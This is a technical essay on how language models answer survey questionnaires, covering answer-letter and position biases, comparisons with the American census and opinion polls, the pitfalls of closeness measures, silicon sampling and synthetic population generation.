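In these tests "A" always came first in the list, so a model might have favoured the first choice rather than the letter. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues separated the two effects in a further experiment on the GPT-2, GPT-Neo, MPT, Pythia and LLaMA models. They shuffled letters and positions independently, so that "B. Male" might appear above "A. Female", and collected 3,000 answer distributions for each model and question. Both letter and position mattered on most questions, but the letter had a significant effect on more questions than position did. The letter's effect also persisted in larger models, while the effect of position weakened.

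The researchers suspected that "A" benefits from being a common first word in English sentences. "I" is even more common, so they replaced the label "B" with "I", and the small models then favoured "I" over "A". This is good evidence for the explanation, because a preference for the first letter of the alphabet would have left "A" ahead. It also means that a small model's answer about a person's sex or insurance partly reflects which words tend to start sentences.

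When the answer options were labeled with letters that have similar frequencies in English, such as "R", "S" and "N", letter bias became somewhat less common, but position bias grew considerably. The models seem to rely on whatever cue the layout offers when the question has little effect on their answers.

People also tend to prefer options near the top of a written list, but models do not simply share this habit. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested nine models on pairs of opinion questions that differed in ways known to shift people's answers, such as a reversed list or a missing middle option. They sampled 50 answers to each version. No model's answers shifted in the same direction as people's on all five kinds of change, and all nine models also changed their answers significantly in response to typos or scrambled letters, which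 are known not to affect people. Survey researchers randomise the order of choices to cancel out the human bias. Randomising also cancels A-bias, but only because the method is arithmetic and works whatever the cause of the bias.

### What remained after averaging

After adjustment, the base models had a normalised entropy of about 1 on nearly every question, whatever their size, so the upward trend disappeared. Instruction-tuned models varied more between questions, though their answers were still generally more evenly spread than people's.

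That extra variation did not consistently bring them closer to the census. Entropy measures how uneven the answers are but not which answer is more likely, so a model that gives "yes" a 95% probability on the childbirth question has the same entropy as one that gives it 5%. The researchers measured closeness with KL divergence, taking the model's distribution as the first argument and averaging over the questions. They compared each model with the whole country, each of the 50 states, and the uniform baseline. Every model was closest to the uniform baseline, and the states that appeared closest to the models were those with the most evenly distributed answers.

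Instruction tuning clearly brought answers closer to the census only among the largest models. GPT-4's answers were the closest of all, but they were nearer to the census than to the uniform baseline on only 6 of the 25 questions.

For base models, the comparison with the uniform baseline adds no evidence beyond the finding that normalised entropy is near 1. The divergence of any distribution from uniform is log k × (1 − normalised entropy), where k is the number of possible answers, so a normalised entropy near 1 already implies that the distribution is close to uniform.

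GPT-4's 6 out of 25 is more informative, but the count depends on the measure. Suppose 5% of people answer "yes" and a model gives "yes" 25%. The model is closer to the people than to an even split by total variation distance (0.20 against 0.25), but closer to the even split by KL divergence with the model first (0.13 against 0.23). KL divergence in this direction heavily penalises probability on answers that few people give, so the model would have to put less than 22% on "yes" to be closer to the people. GPT-4 might therefore be closer to the people on more than six questions under another measure. On a question like sex, where people split almost evenly, it hardly matters whether the model is closer to the people or to the even split.

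### What an even split can and can't establish

If a model chooses answers only by their letter, averaging produces an even split, however strongly the model prefers a letter. An even split therefore doesn't show that these models "think" half of all women gave birth last year. A model that had learned that about half of Americans are women would also end up at 50/50 on the sex question. The adjusted response can't distinguish the two cases, so matching the census on that question isn't evidence that a model has learned the proportion. A uniform result across all 25 questions does show that the content of the answers had little effect on the average.

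A strong letter bias can hide an effect of the content even in the adjusted response. Suppose the words alone would lead a model to give "yes" a probability of 5%, which is odds of 1 to 19, and that the letter "A" multiplies the odds of the answer beside it by 20. The model would then give "yes" a probability of 51% when "yes" is beside "A" and 0.3% when "no" is. The adjusted response is the average of the two, 26%. If the letter multiplied the odds by 1,000, the adjusted response would be 49%.

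The effects of letters and words probably combine in roughly this way, since a language model adds up scores before converting them into probabilities. So for the smallest models, which put nearly all their probability on one letter, the adjusted response would be close to uniform whether or not they had learned anything relevant. The near-uniform answers of the larger base models are better evidence that they had learned nothing relevant, because their letter bias was weaker and a moderate tendency towards "no" should still have been visible after averaging.

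A more basic objection is that the task has no right answer. The prompt asks for "this person's" sex or age but describes nobody, and its standard form gives no country or year. Even odds are therefore a defensible answer to some questions, and a model need not assume that the person speaks English at home or was born in the United States.

The objection is weaker for other questions, such as whether a woman gave birth in the past year or whether a person is deaf. In every country, the large majority would answer no. A sensible guess about an unknown person would therefore heavily favor "no", but the base models' guesses did not.

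The format may also have influenced the models' answers. A question followed by lettered choices and "Answer:" looks like an exam, and exams tend to spread the correct answers fairly evenly across the letters. A base model may therefore be predicting an answer key instead of survey responses.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues can answer part of this, because they repeated the experiment with eight other prompts:

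- Two identified the question as coming from the American Community Survey, and another told the model to answer "as if you lived at a household in the United States".
- One put the questions in the second person ("What is your sex?").
- Two added instructions for choosing an option, one of them with an example of the format.
- Two recast the question as a conversation with an assistant or as an interview.

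The results were very consistent with the original ones, so neither the missing country nor one unlucky wording is likely to explain the even answers. However, to save money, the researchers ran the variations only on models with public weights, which excluded GPT-4. None of the prompts described a particular person or asked for the national share of each answer. All eight used the same method of reading the answer, and the researchers did not search for the prompt that would get the best answers from a model.

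### First-token probabilities and written answers

Reading the letter probabilities suits a base model. An instruction-tuned model may start its reply with "Sure" or a refusal, in which case the letter probabilities describe replies it would rarely write.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had this problem with OpenAI's chat models. On most questions, none of the five most likely first tokens was a choice letter, so they added an instruction to respond with a single letter.

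Such an instruction does not always work. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave six instruction-tuned models 414 opinion questions, each with the choices in ten different orders. They compared the most likely first letter with the answer in the full reply. The two disagreed in up to 66% of cases for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, partly because it refused about half the questions, and in 13% for the 70-billion-parameter version. In five of the six models, written answers were more consistent across orders than first letters were. Some of that consistency may come from refusals, since repeated refusals count as consistent answers.

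Their results also weaken the evidence from one of the census experiment's prompt variations. Wang, Ma and colleagues tried a format example ending in "Answer: C", which the census experiment also used. The larger Llama model's first-token answer was then "C" about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under a plain instruction to start with a letter. Averaging over answer orders cancels a bias towards "C" as well as one towards "A", so a chat model given this prompt could produce evenly spread answers just by copying the example.

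The gap between first-token answers and written answers also appears on questions with correct answers. In *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) shuffled the options in exam questions and measured how much a model's choices varied. For Google's Gemma 7B, the entropy of the choices was 0.87 bits for the first token and 0.56 for the written answer. For one Mistral model, whose first token nearly always matched its written answer, the entropy was 0.52 bits for both. When the two disagreed more than half the time, written answers were less biased than first-token answers, even after the first-token answers were statistically corrected for the model's tendency to favor certain letters.

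Newer open models still answer much more consistently when they write out their answers than when the answers are read from first-token probabilities. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, simulated 32 million answers to political questions with ten models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families. They gave the models profiles and presented the choices with or without letters, in original or reversed order. They measured agreement between these versions with Fleiss's kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two sets of answers. Among models of 32 to 70 billion parameters, kappa was 0.27 when they read first-token probabilities, 0.74 when the software forced the model to write out one valid option, and 0.76 when the model replied freely and then classified its own reply.

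Answers can agree between versions and still be wrong, but forcing the model to choose a valid option also improved predictions of individuals' votes in all three election surveys. Asking the model to write a probability for each choice worked best for matching a group's distribution of answers.

These findings cast doubt on the results for chat models, particularly the smaller ones, but not on those for base models. Using written answers would not necessarily fix the comparison with the census. A chatbot that always replied "no" to the childbirth question would be very close to the national shares, while one that always replied "female" to the sex question would be off by about 50 percentage points.

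### Which generations of models have been tested

The newest models in the census experiment, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3, date from the first half of 2024, and GPT-2 dates from 2019, so the results are best treated as historical. No one appears to have published a repeat of the ACS test on models from 2025 or 2026. The evidence on later models comes from other questionnaires and from studies that describe a person to the model.

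The closest test without a profile had the opposite result. In *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, Lee and Wang (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B, another 2024 model, complete a six-item psychology scale with five choices per item. The model's answers were more concentrated than those of real people, which were spread almost evenly across the choices. The average entropy was 1.24 bits for the model and 2.20 for people, out of a maximum of 2.32. The model chose the midpoint 60% of the time and never used the second or fourth choice.

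The difference may come from the questions or from the method, since Lee and Wang collected generated answers rather than letter probabilities. Either way, models without a profile do not always spread their answers evenly. Giving the model a real person's answers to a personality questionnaire raised the entropy to 2.01 bits, while raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, did not increase it by a comparable amount. This supports the objection that a prompt describing no one understates what a model can do.

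Studies that give models a profile of a respondent show that the spread of answers also depends on the model. On ten questions about family and health, *SocioBench* (2025) found that Llama 3.3 70B concentrated its answers more than people did, while Qwen3-32B tended to spread them more evenly. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) covers more recent commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but always describes a respondent to them.

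Order effects seem to have shrunk in recent chat models but not disappeared. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of models' tendency to agree with their users, found that swapping which letter stood for which verdict had no effect. Changing the order of the options mostly had small effects, except on GPT-5-mini, which shifted 23 percentage points towards the last option on yes/no questions and 16 points towards the first when it restated its answer freely. Small models still show order effects in surveys. When *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the answer scale for Phi-3-mini, a 3.5-billion-parameter model, average answers moved by about a fifth of the scale towards the options listed later.

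Researchers with access to a model's weights can now avoid answer letters altogether. *Necessary for What?* (2026) calculates the probability of each complete answer, though this method can favor short or common phrases. For commercial models that return only text, *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, concludes that reordering the options is still the only workable remedy. Repeating the census experiment on such models would therefore require sampling many replies to each question for each order of its options. The original experiment required about $200 in fees for OpenAI's models and 1,500 hours on graphics processors.

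## Why models appear closest to groups whose answers are evenly spread

A model that spreads its answers evenly across the choices will be closest to whichever group's answers are most evenly spread, even if it has learned nothing about any group. The base models answered the census questions this way after adjustment for the order of the choices. Researchers often compare a model's survey answers with those of several groups and conclude that the model best represents the closest one, but that doesn't follow when the model's answers are evenly spread.

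### The claim that closeness shows representation

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) asked nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls, without describing a respondent for them to answer as. They compared each model's answers with those of 60 American demographic groups using the Wasserstein distance, rescaled so that 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the greatest possible distance, and averaged the scores over the questions.

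The base models were closest to lower-income, moderate, and Protestant or Catholic groups. Santurkar and colleagues suggested that this might be because the models all learned from snapshots of the internet and so mimicked similar pools of writers. Most of the models that OpenAI had trained further with human feedback were closer to liberal, educated and high-income groups. The researchers also found that all the models poorly represented people aged 65 and over, widowed people and frequent churchgoers.

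These are some of the scores for davinci, a base version of GPT-3, and for text-davinci-003, a version trained with human feedback. For the last column, the researchers shuffled the answer choices.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-003, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | 0.674 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | 0.692 |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | 0.639 |
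| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | 0.687 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | 0.708 |
| Aged 18–29 | 0.795 | 0.700 | 0.690 |
| Aged 65 and over | 0.770 | 0.698 | 0.673 |

The gaps between groups are small. Davinci's score for people aged 65 and over is 0.025 below its score for people under 30. Santurkar and colleagues noted that almost none of the workers who gave OpenAI feedback were 65 or over, but this can't explain davinci's gap, because davinci wasn't trained on such feedback.

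### What an evenly spread model is closest to

Suppose a model gives each of k choices the same probability, and the shares of a group's answers are g₁ to gₖ. The KL divergence, with the model's distribution first, is:

KL divergence = −log k − (1/k) Σ log gᵢ

The formula contains only the number of choices and the group's shares. With two choices, the divergence is 0 for a group that splits 50/50 and 0.51 nats for a group that splits 90/10 (nats are the unit when the logarithm is natural). A researcher who treats closeness as representation would conclude that the model represents the evenly split group perfectly and the other group badly, though the model's answers contain no information about either group. On the rescaled Wasserstein measure, the evenly split group would score 1 and the 90/10 group 0.6.

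A model doesn't have to be exactly uniform to appear closest to an evenly spread group. For example, a model might learn only from the 90/10 group, but learn so little that it gives that group's favourite answer a probability of 0.6. Its divergence from the 90/10 group would fall to 0.31, but its divergence from the 50/50 group would be only 0.02. It would have to give the favourite answer a probability above 0.73 to appear closer to the group it learned from.

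Researchers usually measure evenness with entropy, which only approximately predicts how close a model appears to a group when a question has more than two choices. For example, if one group splits equally between the two middle answers on a four-point scale and another splits equally between the two lowest, their entropy is the same. But a model that spreads its answers evenly across all four scores 0.83 for closeness to the first group and 0.67 for the second. On opinion scales, groups whose answers lean toward one end therefore also look badly represented.

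Small samples distort the scores further. If a survey reached only 25 members of a religious group that is evenly split on some question, the sample would miss 50/50 by about eight percentage points on average. A model that splits its answers evenly would then score about 0.92 for the group instead of 1, purely because of sampling error.

### States, American groups and countries

The census results for the 50 states fit this explanation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that, both before and after adjustment, the models appeared closest to the states whose answers were most evenly spread.

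The researchers then turned to the Pew questions and to two international surveys of attitudes, Pew's Global Attitudes Surveys and the World Values Survey. The American data covered about 1,500 questions and 60 demographic groups, and the international data about 2,300 questions and 60 national populations. The researchers used the similarity measures from earlier studies of these surveys, so their choice of KL divergence for the census can't explain the result. Again, a model's closeness to a group rose roughly linearly with the entropy of the group's answers. Every model they ran was closer to the uniform baseline than to any group.

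The explanation also fits the groups in the original claim. In the Pew data, the lowest earners had the most evenly spread answers of any income group, as did moderates of any ideological group and Protestants and Catholics of any religious group. People aged 65 and over had the least evenly spread answers of any age group, as did widowed people of any marital status. Anyone could have predicted much of the base models' ranking from Pew's data alone.

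The smallest model, OpenAI's ada, has 350 million parameters but scored higher than the other eight models for every income group. Ada is unlikely to have learned more about Americans' opinions than davinci, which is 500 times its size. A more even spread of answers would better explain its scores.

Three chat models, Llama 2 70B Chat and the two instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3, were exceptions on the Pew questions. They had used the most computing power in pretraining of all the models compared. Before adjustment for the order of the choices, their closeness to a group was unrelated to the entropy of its answers. After adjustment, they followed the same trend as the other models, so the order of the choices probably caused the exception.

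### A liberal lean that evenness doesn't explain

The explanation works less well for OpenAI's models trained with human feedback. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggested that these models' shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy groups could be an artefact of ordering and letter biases. But they did not run OpenAI's models on the Pew questions, because it would have cost too much.

Santurkar and colleagues shuffled the answer choices, and text-davinci-003 still leaned towards liberals and high earners. Its score was 0.060 higher for liberals than for very conservative people with the choices in their original order, and 0.069 higher after shuffling. The gap between the highest and lowest earners was 0.016 before shuffling and 0.018 after. The study used only one random order per question, but over 1,498 questions a preference for a particular letter should help each group about equally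 often. A tendency to score higher for groups with evenly spread answers would have favoured moderates and low earners. The lean therefore probably reflects the content of the answers.

Even so, text-davinci-003 was further from liberals than davinci was (0.721 against 0.774, where higher means closer). Liberals disagree among themselves, but text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on one choice. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. A model can therefore lean towards a group's most common opinions and still match the group as a whole poorly.

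### Whether models represent groups unequally

These results undermine the use of closeness as evidence that a model represents a group, but they don't show that models represent all groups equally well. Older people may well have written less of the training text, and models may therefore contain less information about them. If a model's answers were nearly uniform, its closeness scores would be much the same whether or not this was true.

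Recent work still relies on the inference. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports that models align more closely with opinion in the United States, Canada and Chile than in Myanmar and Egypt. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which covers Asian public opinion, treats a higher closeness score as better representativeness. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) cites the 2023 study as evidence that models over-represent some groups. A gap in closeness isn't enough to establish such conclusions, though they may be correct. The gap between Canada and Egypt, for example, might exist only because Egyptians' answers are less evenly spread.

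Comparing models with individuals instead of groups doesn't necessarily avoid this problem. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) scores ten models by the distance between each European respondent's answer and the model's most frequent answer. If a model usually chose the middle of the scale, people who also chose the middle would appear best represented.

A better approach is to calculate how close a model with evenly spread answers would be to each group, and check whether the real model is closer. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison for 45 models on 20 datasets of human answers. The prompts described the population whose answers the model had to predict. A model scored 0 if it did no better than evenly spread answers would, and 100 if it matched the human answers perfectly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, with 41, and ten models scored below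 0.

Hu and colleagues also had leading models predict the answers of specific groups. The five models they report scored between 1.3 and 4.6 points lower on this than on predicting the answers of the general population. The drop was largest for groups defined by religious practice (9.9 points) and smallest for those defined by gender (1.2). These figures probably overstate how hard it usually is to predict a group's answers, because the researchers picked questions on which groups differ most.

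The scores don't fully remove the effect of evenness, because Hu and colleagues divide each error by the uniform baseline's average error over the whole dataset, not by its error for that group. If that average were 0.25, a model that always predicts an even split would score 100 for a group that splits 50/50 and −60 for one that splits 90/10. Some of the difference between religion and gender could therefore come from how evenly the groups answer.

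The opposite can also happen. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) found that the number of groups GPT-3.5-Turbo failed to match rose as people's answers became more varied. On the questions with the highest entropy, its answers differed significantly from those of nearly every group. A model that concentrates its answers on too few options would be expected to show this pattern.

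Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agree. The benefit disappeared at a normalised entropy of about 0.8, and above that, where answers are more evenly spread, tuning made predictions worse. A chat model might therefore appear closer to groups whose members agree with one another, for reasons that have little to do with whose writing it learned from.

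### A baseline that ignores demographics

Describing a person to the model lets it answer differently for different groups, but high scores can still be misleading. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four World Values Survey questions, on happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust in other people. The answers came from Australia, Germany, Mexico, Russia and the United States, in three survey rounds between 1995 and 2018. The researchers divided respondents into as many as 687 groups by country, survey round, sex, age, education, employment and marital status, with at least 20 people in each. Each prompt presented a profile as an interview and ended with one of the four questions.

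The study tested six models with public weights, including Google's Gemma 4 31B and Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B, each in its original form and in two versions fine-tuned on German or Mexican survey answers. It also included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and two sets of answers from the older Mixtral 8x7B. For every model except Terra, the study took answers from both token probabilities and written replies, which gave 164 combinations of model version, question and method.

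Their accuracy score is 1 minus the average distance between the model's answers and each group's real answers. The median score was 0.83. A baseline that ignored demographics and predicted the survey average for every group scored between 0.85 and 0.92, depending on the question. It beat the median model on all four questions, and only seven of the 164 combinations beat it. The baseline has an advantage because it uses the survey's own results, but it scores this high without distinguishing between groups, so a score of 0.83 is no evidence that a model can distinguish between them.

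A similar problem arises when a model answers almost the same way for everyone, because it will seem accurate for groups near its usual answer and inaccurate for the rest. Da Silva and colleagues built on a 2025 experiment by Boelaert and colleagues, in which a group's distance from the model's average answer explained up to 95% of the variation in the model's error.

To find out whether the models captured any real differences between groups, da Silva and colleagues calculated a structure score. They measured the distance between every pair of groups in the survey, did the same for each model's answers, and took the rank correlation between the two sets of distances. A score near 1 means the groups furthest apart in the survey are also furthest apart in the model's answers. They counted negative correlations as 0, and the survey-average baseline also gets 0 because it makes all groups identical.

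The structure score was above 0 in 134 of the 164 combinations, so most models captured at least some of the differences between groups. But the median was only 0.06. Each group appears in hundreds of pairs, which rules out an ordinary significance test, and some of the smallest positive scores may be noise.

GPT-5.6 Terra did much better on religious attendance, with an overall score of 0.73. This score is the geometric mean of accuracy, structure and a measure of whether groups differ by the right amount. No component can exceed 1, so the model's structure score must have been at least 0.38. Its overall score on the other three questions was between 0.27 and 0.42.

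The models usually made groups too similar. Excluding Mixtral and the fine-tuned versions, differences between groups were smaller than in the survey in 43 of 52 combinations. In the other nine, the differences were larger but mostly between the wrong groups, as only one of the nine had a structure correlation above 0.1.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* finds that models exaggerate the influence of demographics. In the General Social Survey, people's political views explain about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles, but they explain 60–69% of the variation in the models' answers. This is compatible with the finding above, despite seeming to contradict it, because the percentage also depends on how much people within a group differ. If two equally large groups have averages 0.2 apart and a standard deviation of 0.5 within each, group membership explains about 4% of the variation.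 If the standard deviation falls to 0.1 and the averages stay the same, it explains 50%.

Fine-tuning on Mexican survey answers moved the models' average answer for Mexican groups closer to the survey's by 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1. The structure score within Mexico barely changed, so the models did not get better at distinguishing one group of Mexicans from another.

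## Having models fill in whole questionnaires

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also had models complete the whole census questionnaire, one answer at a time, so that each answer could draw on the earlier ones. A model that has already described someone as a 46-year-old teacher with a degree has much more information to use for the income question than a model asked that question alone. A classifier could still tell the invented people from real ones more than 90% of the time.

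### How a model completes the form

The model answers the same 25 questions as before, in the order of the census form. The researchers draw each answer at random from the model's probabilities and add it to a summary of the answers so far, which goes into the prompt for the next question. Income comes last, so its prompt includes the other 24 answers.

Each model with public weights filled in the form 100,000 times. GPT-4 filled it in only 500 times because of the cost. The researchers got similar results when they kept the full text of earlier questions in the prompt and when they presented the form as an interview.

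This procedure doesn't correct early mistakes. If a model chose evenly among the seven age ranges, about 14% of its invented people would be under five, compared with about 6% of Americans. Even if the model then answered every other question sensibly for a small child, the population would have too few workers, spouses and graduates.

### The discriminator test

Twenty-five yes/no questions would allow more than 33 million different rows, and many of the census questions have more than two choices. There are too many combinations to compare the real and invented shares of each, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used a classifier. They mixed each model's rows with an equal number of randomly chosen census rows and trained XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, to label each row as real or invented. They then tested it on rows not used in training.

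The classifier was right more than 90% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing, whether or not the researchers had shuffled the answer choices to cancel A-bias. For GPT-4, it had only about 1,000 rows for training and testing. That makes the result less precise but no less striking, since a classifier with few examples usually misses some differences.

For comparison, the researchers also had the classifier distinguish real residents of one state from an equally large sample of people in the other states. It separated the models' rows from the census far more accurately than it separated any state's residents from other Americans. Real populations overlap, which limits accuracy. For example, if half of a state's residents were Hispanic, compared with a fifth of people elsewhere, a classifier that used only that answer would be right 65% of the time.

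### From accuracy to distance

The classifier's accuracy sets a minimum for the total variation distance between the two sets of rows. Write p(x) for the share of census rows with a particular combination of answers x, and q(x) for the share of invented rows with it. The best possible classifier assigns each combination to whichever source produces it more often. With equal numbers of each kind of row, its accuracy is:

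best accuracy = ½ Σ max(p(x), q(x))

The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the difference between them. The averages add up to 1 over all combinations, and the half-differences add up to the total variation distance, so:

best accuracy = (1 + total variation distance) / 2

Identical populations give an accuracy of 0.5, and populations with no rows in common give 1. An accuracy of 0.9 therefore implies a distance of at least 0.8. The distance could be larger, because a better classifier might find differences that XGBoost missed.

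According to the paper's appendix, the distance is larger than 0.9, but that would require an accuracy of 95%. The appendix seems to use the accuracy itself as the bound. Correcting this hardly affects the conclusion, because a distance of 0.8 still means that at least four in five of a model's rows would have to change for its population to match the census.

A large distance is easier to reach over 25 questions than on one, because small clues add up. Suppose that on each of four unrelated yes/no questions, 5% of real people answer "yes" and a model answers "yes" half the time. A classifier that saw only those four answers could correctly tell whether they came from a person or the model 88% of the time. Since base models had split their answers almost evenly on single questions, wrong totals could explain much of the classifier's success. The test doesn't show how much they explain, or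 whether the answers within a row also fitted together badly.

### Why correct totals don't make realistic people

Correcting the totals alone would not make the rows realistic. Suppose 20% of a population are children, 50% are married, and no child is married. If the marriage answers were shuffled at random among everyone, both totals would stay the same, but about half the children would be recorded as married.

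| | Real rows | Shuffled rows |
|---|---|---|
| Child, married | 0% | 10% |
| Child, unmarried | 20% | 10% |
| Adult, married | 50% | 40% |
| Adult, unmarried | 30% | 40% |

Both files have the same shares of children and of married people, but a tenth of the people in the shuffled file are married children. The total variation distance between the files is 0.20. With more columns, shuffling would also produce other impossible combinations, such as nine-year-old surgeons and veterans who never served, and the distance would grow.

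In an earlier version of the paper, which covered 25 models, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested for these links between answers by training classifiers to predict whether the income in a row was above $52,000 from the other 24 answers. On real census rows, the best classifier was right about 82% of the time, compared with 72% for always giving the more common answer. On the models' rows, no classifier did significantly better than always giving the more common answer. This held for large and small models, with or without instruction tuning, and results were similar for predicting other answers.

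The invented people's incomes therefore seem to have had little to do with their age, schooling or work. The test can miss weak links, though, because it relies on accuracy. In the earlier example, accuracy did not improve when the profile revealed who had a degree. AUC would have been more sensitive.

### Silicon sampling starts from real people

These results appear to conflict with an influential earlier paper, *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), which reported that GPT-3 closely reproduced the relationships between Americans' characteristics, attitudes and votes. Its method, "silicon sampling", gives the model a description of a real survey respondent and has it answer a further question as that person.

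They justified it by splitting the model's joint distribution into two parts, where B is a person's background and V is their vote:

P(V, B) = P(V | B) × P(B)

People who write online are not a cross-section of voters, so a model trained on the internet will have the wrong distribution of backgrounds, P(B). Argyle and colleagues therefore took the backgrounds from a national survey, which makes the mix of people right by design, and used the model only for P(V | B), the probability of a vote given a background.

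One experiment used the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running study of voters. GPT-3 received up to ten facts about each respondent, including party identification and ideology, and predicted their vote for president. For 2016, its predictions matched respondents' reported votes 87% of the time, with a kappa of 0.73. Agreement was 97% for strong partisans, whose party nearly determines their vote, and 62% for independents.

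Another experiment came closer to filling in a questionnaire. Argyle and colleagues wrote out twelve questions from the 2016 survey as an interview, supplied a respondent's real answers to eleven, and had GPT-3 answer the twelfth. They repeated this for each question and for 4,270 respondents, then kept the 1,782 cases with no missing answers. They compared how strongly each pair of answers was related in the real and generated data, using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (perfectly associated). On average, the values for GPT-3 were only 0.026 lower. They did not check whether GPT-3's answers matched those of individual respondents.

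That average makes the match look closer than it was. Most of the real relationships were weak, and cases where GPT-3 overstated a relationship cancelled out cases where it understated one. Excluding age, the typical gap in either direction was about 0.06, while the average association among real respondents was 0.15. For instance, the link between church attendance and ideology was 0.28 among real respondents and 0.12 or less for GPT-3.

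The comparisons involving age are almost uninformative. Chance alone raises Cramér's V when a variable has many categories, and age seems to have entered the calculation in single years. With 73 ages and 1,782 people, age and an unrelated answer would give a value of about 0.20. The actual values for age ranged from 0.18 to 0.25 in the human data and from 0.18 to 0.23 for GPT-3.

GPT-3's totals were also far off, even though each prompt contained eleven real answers:

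| | Real respondents | GPT-3's answers |
|---|---|---|
| White | 80% | 97% |
| Male | 48% | 76% |
| Graduate degree | 20% | 0.2% |
| Average age | 50 | 35 |
| Voters who chose neither Clinton nor Trump | 8% | 52% |

When Argyle and colleagues lowered GPT-3's sampling temperature almost to zero, so that it nearly always gave its most likely answer, the model identified every respondent as white. Silicon sampling avoids the worst of this problem as long as the researcher takes sex, race and schooling from real people instead of asking the model for them.

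### Why both results can hold

Inventing a person takes a long chain of predictions. The model has to get the distribution of the first answer right, then the second given the first, and so on to the last:

P(x₁, …, x₂₅) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x₂₅ | x₁, …, x₂₄)

Argyle and colleagues tested only the final kind of step, in which the model predicts one answer from a person's real answers to all the other questions. A model might predict a real teacher's health insurance accurately, because teachers usually have it, and still generate far too many insured teachers when it fills in whole questionnaires.

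Errors along the chain can also add up. If the model's probabilities were off by an average of 0.04 at each of the 25 steps, the distance between the finished populations could be as large as 1. Real answers in the prompt prevent this because they replace the answers the model would have generated.

To check that the difference did not come only from using two surveys, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had models fill in the same 2016 ANES questions from a blank form, using Argyle and colleagues' interview format. A classifier distinguished the models' answers from real respondents' with at least 99% accuracy, which implies a distance of at least 0.98. The researchers left out OpenAI's models because of the cost, so nobody has compared the two procedures on GPT-3 in this way.

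Silicon sampling is easier, but it can be unreliable. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) tested a fast and a slow version of the method with OpenAI's much newer GPT-5.4. Both produced samples that differed meaningfully from the human ones.

### Newer models prompted alone

Later researchers have had models write complete records at once rather than answer question by question. In *Using Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Survey Data for Geographically Explicit Population Synthesis*, Anderson, Von Hoene and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro invent respondents to a 2023 government health survey. They gave the model the name of the survey, the state, and 14 questions with their possible answers, and asked it to make the data as realistic as possible. The prompt included no example records or target percentages. Each request produced 75 records, and the researchers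 repeated it until they had 6,220 for Colorado and 3,044 for Mississippi.

They measured the error in each column with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a variant of KL divergence that compares each distribution with the average of the two. It runs from 0 to 1 and stays finite when one distribution has a share of zero. The average error was 0.031. Sex matched almost perfectly, while health insurance had the largest error, at 0.129. Both models made Coloradans healthier than Mississippians, as in the real data, but slightly exaggerated the difference.

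These columns are probably much better than those of the older base models, which gave almost the same answers whatever the question. The prompt was also very different, because it named a real population and asked the model to reproduce it. But GPT-4.1's data contained no uninsured people. For research on access to health care, that gap would matter more than the good average. Anderson and colleagues mostly examined single columns, so their results don't show whether a classifier could tell the invented rows from real ones.

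In *A Large Language Model for Feasible and Diverse Population Synthesis*, Lim, Yun and colleagues (2025) looked at combinations of characteristics. They treated just over a million records from South Korean travel surveys as the whole population. Each record had 13 characteristics, such as age, type of work, income and car ownership. They drew a random 5% of the records to represent the sample a planner might have, then showed GPT-4o a few records from that sample and had it generate about a million people.

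GPT-4o produced only 40,666 different combinations of characteristics. These covered 50.2% of the people in the full data, less than the 56.4% covered by the 5% sample itself, so a planner could have represented more of the population by copying the sample. GPT-4o mostly produced typical people and rarely produced unusual ones, such as an old person living alone in the countryside.

Most of the people it did produce were plausible. Of these people, 84.6% had a combination of answers that occurs somewhere in the full data, and a few of the rest may have real combinations that are too rare to appear in a million records.

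A model can also produce no implausible records and still get the mix of records wrong. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMSynthor*, tested several methods on artificial records of online purchases. Records from a prompted language model broke none of their plausibility rules, which excluded purchases such as very cheap furniture. But the total variation distance for product category was 0.44, so nearly half the purchases would have had to change category to correct the mix.

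That experiment can also be used to check the formula relating accuracy to distance. With a distance of 0.441, the best possible classifier should be right 72.1% of the time. The classifier Tang and colleagues trained on that column was right 71.5% of the time.

### Models corrected with real statistics

Researchers who need a usable population rarely rely on the model alone. Lim and colleagues also trained small language models, versions of GPT-2 with only 82 million parameters, on the 5% sample. These models covered 76–80% of the population, and 91–95% of the people they invented had a combination found in the full data. Versions up to nine times larger did no better. Training on real records evidently helped more than GPT-4o's far greater size.

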